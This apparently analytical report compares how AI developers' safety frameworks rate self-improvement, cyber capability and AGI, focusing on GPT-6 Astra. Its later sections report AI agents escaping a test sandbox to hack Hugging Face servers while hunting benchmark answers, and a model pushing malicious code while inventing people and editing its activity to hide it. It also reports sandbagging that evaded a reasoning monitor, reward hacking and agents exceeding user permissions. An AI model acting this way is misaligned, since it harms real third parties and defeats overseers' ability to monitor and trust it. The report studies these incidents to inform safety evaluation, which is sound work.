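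Anthropic illustrates its definition with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, giving an "effective scale-up" of 3 × 3, or 9. Doubling the pace means making two such years of progress in one, so it requires a scale-up of about 9 × 9, or 81, rather than 18. In general, progress at k times this pace gives a scale-up of 9ᵏ a year.

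Doubling researchers' productivity would achieve less, because researchers mainly improve methods and can't double the growth in computing power just by working faster. The table shows what happens if their work affects only efficiency.

| One year of progress | Growth in computing power | Gain in efficiency | Effective scale-up | Pace compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
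| Methods improve at twice the normal pace | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Methods improve at three times the normal pace | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

The last column is the logarithm of the scale-up divided by the logarithm of 9. Even if doubling researchers' productivity made methods improve twice as fast, overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast. The effect would be smaller still if researchers got in one another's way or ran out of easy ideas. If the pace at which methods improved rose with the square root of productivity, for instance, researchers would have to be nine times as productive to triple that pace, which would double the pace of overall progress.

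The distinction matters because a company could easily announce that AI had doubled its researchers' output even if overall AI progress had sped up only slightly. The companies' figures are also far apart. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's fivefold pace would mean a scale-up of 9⁵, or about 59,000, if it lasted a full year.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its definition

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the February 2026 rewrite, described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic found that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. Version 3.1, in April, specified the rate of progress. Anthropic called this a clarification, but a company could cross the threshold much sooner if the threshold were doubled productivity.

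Version 3.4 dealt with a harder case in July, in which the supply of new chips tightens and good ideas become scarcer. Without AI, the yearly scale-up would fall from 9-fold to 3-fold, but AI research tools bring it back to 9-fold. At 3-fold a year, a 9-fold scale-up would take two years, so AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been, even though progress is no faster than before.

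Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which is meant to catch "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". If other factors slow progress as fast as AI speeds it up, the trend may continue unchanged. The current definition therefore requires progress to be at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, and at least twice the fastest pace it has seen without such contributions over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly be a large part of the cause, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

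This suits a threshold for runaway progress, but it misses a company that has come to depend on AI for half of its progress. That company's models would be doing a great deal of research that people might struggle to check, even though progress looked normal from outside. Anthropic warns that AI may eventually do much of the research used to assess AI's own risks, and could manipulate the evidence. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned systems covers some of that danger because it depends on how much people rely on a model.

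### Evidence from pretraining

In late November OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. For n tokens,

loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n,

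where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 25% chance would have a loss of 1.39, and one that gave it a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. Lower is better.

From these data, METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Under standard scaling laws, the decline would be expected to slow, because each increase in computing power brings a smaller gain than the last. For example, if every tenfold increase removed a tenth of the avoidable loss, that loss would fall from 1.00 to 0.90 and then to 0.81. An acceleration implies that something else changed, such as training methods, data or the growth in computing power.

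Seven is larger than the factor of two in Anthropic's threshold or the factor of five in OpenAI's, but the numbers measure different things, since Anthropic's refers to AI's overall capabilities and OpenAI's to the time between generations of models. A given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed change in either, and better predictions of code may not improve other work equally. Later stages of training and the software around a model also affect what it can do.

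The cause of the speed-up is also uncertain. OpenAI's post suggests that AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so people or computing power may have contributed more than AI to the speed-up so far. A single large improvement could also produce a steep drop that doesn't continue. Because the data come from OpenAI's models, they can't show that anyone used a Google model to accelerate progress, as Google's threshold requires.

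### Evidence from the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is closer to what Anthropic wants to measure. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra.

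OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. A gain of 5 points in those 67 days is about 27 points a year, almost exactly double the trend. But two models are too few to establish a new rate. If each score were off by one point, the true gain could be from 3 to 7 points, or from 16 to 38 points a year. The companies may also have had the models before they released them.

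A full year at double the trend would take the best score from 174 to about 202 by November 2027. Even that might not show that Anthropic's threshold had been met. Anthropic's baseline excludes significant help from AI, but AI was already helping researchers during part of the period since September 2024. Equal gains on the index also may not represent equal progress in research ability. And nobody can tell from a score alone whether a better model came from automated research, more computing power or a larger staff, though Anthropic's definition requires only that automation be a plausible cause.

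### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI rated all of its GPT-5.6 models below High for self-improvement. It reached the same conclusion about the next model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), even though it rated that model Critical in cybersecurity. Five tests informed the self-improvement rating:

- **Research debugging:** finding the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days
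- **Kernel writing:** producing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware
- **Small-scale pretraining:** training a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on one chip
- **Further training:** improving an existing model within five hours
- **Machine-learning competitions:** solving 72 problems that require designing and training models

On the debugging test, Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. This was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below the score OpenAI uses as a sign of High capability. OpenAI thinks debugging may be an early indicator of research ability because it requires searching through a lot of information but not building new infrastructure. Bugs also waste computing power and delay experiments, so a model that found them quickly could speed up research even without original ideas.

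A model's score on the pretraining test is the share of the original training time it saves. Cutting training from 100 minutes to 40, for example, would score 60%. The best human solution scores 72.38%. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that success on this small task doesn't show that a model can design and run a frontier model's training.

The High threshold describes how much a model helps OpenAI's researchers compared with 2024, but none of the five tests measures that. A model could pass every test and help very little if researchers had to check all its work, or it could fail several and still save them weeks. OpenAI's figures on how heavily its researchers use agents are more direct evidence, but they don't establish that the help was as good as a mid-career engineer's. Three days after publishing the system card, OpenAI declared that it had reached its research-intern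 goal. This is compatible with the system card's judgment because an intern can be useful without being as useful as a mid-career engineer.

A model might also score low on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a software-engineering benchmark and hide it, and a monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught none of the cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect such behavior. This makes a low score weaker evidence of low ability. But the researchers had instructed Astra to deceive them, so the result doesn't show that it held back in the self-improvement tests.

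OpenAI's rating changed within 11 weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Astra is the first model OpenAI has released publicly to meet it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, launched the same day, falls below the threshold, though it has the same ratings as Astra in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

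Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for admitting that the model is High "rather than dodging", but doubts that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough if they mattered most. For self-improvement, the framework specifically requires strong security at High. OpenAI treats this threshold largely as a warning to make progress on the safety research, operations and security it will need by the time a model becomes Critical.

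### Anthropic's declaration

Anthropic's judgments have also become less reassuring over the year. In February, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. But it was finding this harder to rule out, and described the assessments as "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that its precautions wouldn't depend entirely on that judgment.

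Zinner reports that in November Anthropic declared the current threshold met because of what it expected from future models. The declaration therefore doesn't mean that Claude can already replace Anthropic's researchers, or that the Epoch index has risen at twice its usual rate for a year.

Anthropic expects progress to become fast enough to meet its threshold. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's rating of High but not Critical, which applies to a current model. If automation tripled the normal pace of progress, that would pass Anthropic's threshold and probably Google's threshold for acceleration, but it would not meet OpenAI's fivefold test.

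The companies also face different consequences for declaring a threshold met. OpenAI must halt development at Critical. Google can continue development at either of its research thresholds, but it requires a safety case before high-risk internal use and before public release. Anthropic plans to publish reports on its security, monitoring and alignment work, with a review by at least one disinterested outside expert. It recommends much more for the whole industry, including controls that even a company's chief executive couldn't bypass.

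Anthropic's two promises to delay development also depend on whether a model has crossed this threshold. That makes them hard to apply when Anthropic bases its declaration on the expected pace of progress, which doesn't identify the model that crossed. Even if a model had clearly crossed, the promise that applies when Anthropic has a clear lead over competitors would probably not apply in late 2026, since Epoch AI reported on November 17 that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index.

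## How different schemes rate GPT-6 Astra and its rivals

OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. OpenAI's president has suggested that Astra may mark the arrival of AGI, while a co-founder of DeepMind thinks AGI has yet to arrive. Most of these judgments are compatible because they concern different abilities or products, or use different definitions.

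### The evidence for the Critical rating

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it lacked the evidence to rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It rated the model Critical on September 1 and began releasing it on September 3. One way for a model to qualify as Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, is the most striking score but the least informative. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the source code, a short description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, then tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. It gets five attempts at each flaw, and one complete success earns full credit, so a model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would be expected to get full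 credit for about 97% of the flaws (1 − 0.5⁵).

OpenAI also suspects contamination, meaning Astra may have learned about these old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead attacked the software through a different one it recalled.

OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a success rate of 39.0%, while an appendix that OpenAI added to the system card later in September gives 31.5%. These rates are equivalent to about six to eight of the 20 flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, so Astra's lead is large on either figure. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

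The expert assessments come closest to the definition of Critical. OpenAI's security experts had Astra try to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised the model for safety and checked its results, but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra could search the web and run up to 64 subagents. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. On the operating system, it found a way to get from an ordinary user's access to full control in less than 12 hours.

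Tests by Irregular, an outside company, were less clear-cut. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group. According to the system card, Astra's successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

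This seems to count against a rating that requires success on "many hardened" systems. But Irregular ran its tests without access to the public internet, so Astra had less support than in OpenAI's own trials, and both sets of results could be accurate. The system card describes only two successes on hardened targets in any detail, and OpenAI had to judge whether these were enough to infer "many".

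### The UK's hardest simulated network

Stronger outside evidence came three months after the rating, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

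Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

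GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs, but it would still have about a 5% chance of doing so if its true success rate on this network were only 76% (0.76¹¹). More importantly, all the runs used one network, so they measure how consistently it succeeds there, not how often it would succeed across many networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards.

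AISI still thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. That seems reasonable, because the rating concerns what a model can do without safeguards, and Zero Energy tests a whole attack, whereas ExploitBench tests one step. The lack of defenders is a bigger gap, since a real company might notice an intruder during a 43-hour attack.

### What the rating changed

During development, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of Astra and restricted access to them. Each version had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and then went through a period of limited use. The company's new monitoring covered all of the model's tool use. OpenAI suspended any work on Astra that didn't yet meet these requirements.

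OpenAI then released the model in stages, starting with a limited group of organizations. The launch version reviews code for security flaws and fixes them, but it refuses more advanced work, such as writing an attack to prove that a flaw is real. Vetted defenders can get looser restrictions through the Daybreak Blue program. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write such attacks under its normal safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The underlying model is equally capable in both cases, but someone who rated only the version with normal safeguards would not call it Critical.

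No regulator required these steps before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that the US government's review was voluntary and that the European Commission has the power to evaluate a model only once it is on the market.

Legal tiers based on computing power would have covered Astra whatever its results on the hacking tests. OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 chips. If each chip completed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the figure used earlier for a smaller company, they would together pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about three days and California's 10²⁶ in about 29. Astra's training run, OpenAI's largest ever, very likely took longer than that.

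### Why the same model is not Critical in biology

Astra barely improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in some of OpenAI's biology tests for Critical capability. One test, from Dyno Therapeutics, concerns the protein shells of viruses used to carry genes into cells. The model studies 5,000 variants of a shell and predicts how well 1,100 others will assemble. The score measures how closely the predicted ranking matches the laboratory ranking, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Astra scored 0.528 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529, both below OpenAI's threshold of 0.600. A simple prediction made with a freely available protein model scores 0.288.

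Another test uses unpublished measurements of a human protein called SHP2. The model is given the results for about half of 411 small changes to the protein and predicts the rest. The score, R², measures how much of the variation in the results the predictions explain. Astra scored 0.40, above GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.30 but well below the threshold of 0.60. It was also below the threshold on two other tests, one on how viruses enter cells and one on how they evolve.

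OpenAI set all these thresholds itself. For the shell test, it relied on guidance from experts inside and outside the company. For SHP2, it held internal discussions and surveyed 14 outside experts. It calls the thresholds preliminary and says the one for SHP2 was difficult to choose. Both Astra and its predecessor would have exceeded a shell test threshold of 0.52, but that alone would not have made either model Critical, because OpenAI considers all its evidence together.

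The tests are also indirect, since none of them involves designing a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI chose them because skill at predicting how proteins and viruses behave might carry over to harmful design. A low score is therefore somewhat reassuring, provided the model performed as well as it could.

Astra's High rating in biology also depends on judgment. OpenAI ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, and Astra passed the threshold on three. On one of those three, it answered 63.3% of questions correctly, below the 80% threshold, but OpenAI counted refusals as correct, which raised the score to 90%. This rule is cautious because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. OpenAI treats Astra as High out of caution and says further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

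### Has AGI arrived?

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Fortune (2026) reports that he also thought it reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he left users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

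Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder, seems to disagree that Astra is already "minimal AGI". On November 25, Digg reported that he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. If he thought Astra qualified, his estimate would be close to 100%.

The two men use the term "AGI" differently. Brockman described AGI as arriving in pieces, and Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes him calling it a "gray, fuzzy thing". Brockman connected the new era with Astra's ability to use a computer as a person does. He also imagined people looking back in a few years and asking when AGI appeared, and Information Age quotes his answer that "it might be about this model". On this view, a model can mark the beginning of AGI while still having obvious weaknesses.

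By contrast, a single important gap in ordinary cognitive skills could disqualify a model under Legg's definition of minimal AGI, no matter how good it was at mathematics or hacking. Someone could therefore agree with Brockman that an era has begun and with Legg that minimal AGI has not arrived.

They do disagree about the definition in OpenAI's charter, which Legg thinks Astra does not meet. Fortune's version is even stricter. It requires a system to match or outperform people at all economically valuable work, not just most of it.

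OpenAI's own results give Legg some support. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, 40.9% on internal data science tasks and 50.0% on internal design tasks. The tests are hard, so these scores don't mean the typical worker would do better. But they also don't show that Astra outperforms people at most paid work. Brockman's claim is easier to defend as a prediction about how historians will date AGI than as a claim that Astra meets the charter's definition.

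### Placing Astra in the matrix

Morris and colleagues' matrix allows a more precise question than whether AGI has arrived, but using it requires knowing how a system ranks against skilled adults in percentiles, which most benchmarks don't report. The system card has a few useful comparisons in biology.

| Laboratory task | Astra | Human comparison | Level it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 55.8% | 36 virologists averaged 22.1%, and the 78th percentile was 30.8% | At least Competent |
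| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 48.4% | The 80th percentile of 12 experts was 36.4% | At least Competent |
| Correcting errors in published procedures | 41.4% | The 80th percentile of 19 scientists was 54% | Below Expert |

These three tasks are closely related, but the results on them support different levels. The human groups are also small. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three people. Astra refused some of the questions, so its scores may understate its capability.

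Other fields require more guesswork. Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest group of problems in FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. It also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240. These results suggest that Astra belongs near the top of the scale in at least some of mathematics. On ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar environments, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But that baseline is not a percentile, and Astra's score depends heavily on the software around it.

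Anyone rating Astra as a general system also has to decide things the matrix doesn't specify, such as which domains to test, which people to compare it with, how many domains count as "most", and how to treat refusals and tool use. The number of attempts allowed matters too. On a test of analyzing software without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one try and 99.2% within four.

If "most" means a simple majority of academic and computer-based domains, Competent AGI seems a sensible rating for Astra, which probably matches the median skilled adult across a wide range of such tasks. Expert AGI would require the 90th percentile across most of them, and there is much less evidence for that outside mathematics, science and programming.

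The rule that Morris, Altman and colleagues adopted in 2026 could give Astra a lower rating, because it rates a model by its weakest general ability. Long-term memory is one possible weak point. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a long job that no longer fit in its working context. Someone who judges only the result might count this as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call it a workaround, and a rater who agreed with them could keep Astra at Emerging.

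OpenAI's five stages are easier to apply but less informative, because meeting a stage's description doesn't show how many other jobs a system can do. Astra acts on a user's behalf, as stage 3 requires, and its result on prime numbers fits the looser wording of stage 4, AI that can aid in invention.

### One model at several levels of autonomy

Astra has no single place on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the user's role depends on the product.

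In an ordinary chat, a person might ask Astra to explain a contract and then decide what to do. This is level 1, where the user is the operator. If the person and Astra draft the contract together and edit each other's work, the user is a collaborator, which is level 2.

In Codex, Astra can plan and carry out a job while asking the user questions. According to OpenAI, it keeps working on the parts that don't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions about minor matters but waits for a decision on important ones. A user who answers the questions is a consultant (level 3), while one who answers only the important ones is closer to an approver (level 4).

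On September 29, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud. It handles recurring work, delegates to subagents, and contacts its user through ChatGPT, text messages, email or Slack. Under OpenAI's confirmation policy, dots must ask before taking certain actions, which puts them at about level 4. OpenAI's testers also tried telling a dot never to ask permission. A dot that obeyed completely would be close to level 5, though its user could still send it new instructions, which the observer at level 5 can't do.

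OpenAI rates dots Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry because Astra powers them, but their greater autonomy creates problems that those ratings don't capture. In one test, a dot worked through a series of related tasks whose permissions often changed without the user saying so. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of runs for moderately exceeding what the user had authorized when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% when there were ten. None of the runs involved a severe breach. Longer assignments gave the same model more chances to apply a permission to a task it no longer covered.

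### How Anthropic and Google treat cyber capability

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier AISI test, an attack on a small and weakly defended company network. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold, so it didn't require the company to respond to this result. Anthropic restricted the model anyway, offering it to selected organizations for defensive work under a program called Project Glasswing.

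In practice, Anthropic's decision resembled OpenAI's staged release of Astra, since both companies gave defenders access to abilities that they withheld from the public. It also fits Mowshowitz's view that developers will respond to an obvious danger whether or not it crosses a threshold. But OpenAI had already published a definition of Critical, so outsiders could compare the evidence with it. Anthropic had published no threshold for when its restrictions should begin or end, so it could adapt them to the circumstances more easily, but it was also harder for outsiders to hold the company to them.

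The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that all three companies belong to, says every member's framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk. That describes Anthropic's earlier policies better than its current one. The forum also acknowledges that cyber thresholds are hard to set, partly because the same skills help defenders.

Google's cyber CCL is closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical threshold, because a Gemini 4 model could reach the CCL by helping attackers, without being able to find and exploit new flaws on its own. A Gemini model at the CCL would therefore not necessarily be as capable as Astra.

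Google's single cyber threshold also doesn't distinguish between models above it. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High and Astra Critical, and Zero Energy separated them completely, but under Google's framework both might be past the threshold and face the same basic requirements. OpenAI's two thresholds also distinguish Astra from GPT-6 Sol, a model in the same family that OpenAI rates High.

There is little evidence for ranking the companies' best models directly. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test others. OpenAI's launch post compares scores on ExploitGym, in which models try to turn 869 known flaws into attacks. Astra scored 42.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%. That suggests Fable 5.1 was closer to High than to Critical by OpenAI's standards, but one competitor's benchmark isn't enough to determine the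 rating, and Fable 5.1 is not a Mythos model.

### Real disagreements and different questions

Only a few of the differences among these ratings are real disagreements. Legg and Brockman appear to disagree about whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of AGI. Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether cyber capability needs its own threshold. Raters using Morris and colleagues' matrix could also disagree about Astra's level, because its rules leave so much open. The remaining schemes measure different things, so their ratings of Astra don't conflict.

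| Scheme | Unit rated | Rating | Consequence | Source of any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: cybersecurity | Astra without its safeguards | Critical | Strict controls during development and a restricted release | Whether the tests cover "many" hardened systems |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry | Astra | High | Safeguards before release | Where to set the test thresholds |
| OpenAI: self-improvement | Astra | Below High | No special safeguards | None with the cyber rating, which concerns another ability |
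| Brockman's "AGI era" | A period of progress, perhaps beginning with Astra | Reasonable to say it has begun | None | Whether Astra meets OpenAI's charter |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Any AI system | 65% chance before 2028 | None | Which tasks a typical person can do |
| Levels of AGI | Astra with a chosen set of software | Competent by a majority rule, possibly Emerging by its floor | None | The meaning of "most", the tasks and the comparison group |
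| OpenAI's five stages | Astra and the products built on it | Stage 3, with some stage-4 work | None | Whether aiding in invention is enough for stage 4 |
| Feng and colleagues' user roles | Each product or way of using it | 1 or 2 in chat, 3 or 4 in Codex, about 4 for dots | None unless someone requires a certificate | None, because the products differ |
| Anthropic's policy: cyber | Mythos models | No rating | None under the policy, though Anthropic restricted access | Whether cyber needs a threshold |
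| Google's cyber CCL | Astra, if Google's rules applied to it | Very probably past the CCL | Security near level 2+, misuse safeguards and a safety case | None with Critical, which is a higher bar |
| EU and California computing thresholds | The model's training | Almost certainly above both | Legal duties to manage and report risk | None, because they don't measure hacking skill |

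## Risks that the schemes leave out

The schemes that carry consequences mostly rate one model at a time, by the worst harm it could cause or help someone cause. This approach leaves out several events of 2026 that developers treated as warnings, as well as most effects of AI on opinion and work.

### Harm before release and below the top level

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were supposed to be cut off from the internet broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. Agents went looking for the answers to these unsolved tasks. They set up an unauthorized message board on OpenAI's own servers, got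 onto the internet and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

According to OpenAI's technical report, between July 11 and July 13 agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its network, and copied four private code repositories and some internal data. Agents also compromised OpenAI's research systems, though OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. None of this raised the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the automated grader would check how they had found it.

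OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to the same benchmark, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out the server that held the message board. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. The alert that led OpenAI to the break-in came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had announced it.

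OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, a High rating in cybersecurity. It had not rated the research model Critical, because it gave no model that rating until September. For a model at High, the Preparedness Framework required strong security during development, but it required safeguards against the model's own misbehavior only for large-scale internal use. A test of a model that only a few employees used probably didn't count as large-scale use. OpenAI could have applied the framework sooner, because it allows the company to assess an unfinished model that might pose a severe risk during development, but the company itself decides when a model meets that condition.

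The damage was also far below what the framework calls severe. A dozen similar break-ins might not even cause $1 billion in losses, the lower threshold in OpenAI's legal framework.

Descriptive scales don't address the problem because they set no requirements. Anthropic's misalignment threshold and Google's tracked level for misalignment come closest to covering it, because both cover how a company uses a model internally. But a threshold doesn't by itself prevent accidents. Anthropic has counted four incidents in which a configuration mistake connected Claude to the open internet during a hacking test, although the model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access.

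OpenAI argues that its customers don't use models in this state. The test ran without the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In later experiments, OpenAI gave a model the standard instructions and software of its coding product, Codex, and the model attacked systems outside the task at less than 1% of the original rate. The automatic reviewer in Codex would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These preliminary results are encouraging about OpenAI's products, but they don't excuse a framework that required relatively little protection when models run with the fewest safeguards. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use but raised the concern that the suggested safeguards were inadequate.

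A capability threshold may also be the wrong tool for this problem. AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Developers could apply that rule to every test without waiting for a capability rating.

### What a model tends to do

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a mistake that the institute learned from. In July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organizations.

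| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

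The test's design contributed to this behavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, and AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed. The percentages in the table are rough because the runs weren't fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found them and reused its accounts.

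Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", so it might have believed that they were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the moment before the attack. An agent on a long job periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers edited Mythos 5's summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue with a simulated internet or asked it directly about the maintainer.

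After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. An instruction from the user might have worked better than a line in a summary, but the model clearly had the relevant information and often failed to act on it.

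Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, produced no attacks to analyze. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw clear evidence of a gap in three models.

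A capability level can't separate two equally able models that behave differently, because it covers only one of the factors that determine harm. For a model acting on its own,

expected harm = n × a × s × h,

where n is the number of runs, a is the chance that the model attempts an unauthorized attack, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. Suppose two models both succeed in 30% of the attacks they attempt. One attempts an unauthorized attack in a fifth of its runs, the other in one run out of 5,000. Over 10,000 runs, the first would be expected to carry out 600 successful attacks (10,000 × 0.2 × 0.3) and the second 0.6. A capability test tells both models to attack and removes their refusals. It therefore measures s, and both models get the same level.

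Training can make two models differ in this way. During one training run that contributed to its research model, OpenAI found that the model sometimes earned rewards for getting around the limits of its environment, and that it did so increasingly often. The Codex experiments suggest that the setting matters too. When OpenAI changed the instructions and software around a model, its behavior improved more than a hundredfold. A propensity rating would therefore have to apply to a model in a particular setup.

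Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, OpenAI's five stages and METR's time horizon leave propensity out by design. Under their safety frameworks, the companies mostly consider it after they have set a level, when they judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's definitions of High and Critical, for example, would put Mythos 5 at the same level as an equally skilled model that never attacked anyone.

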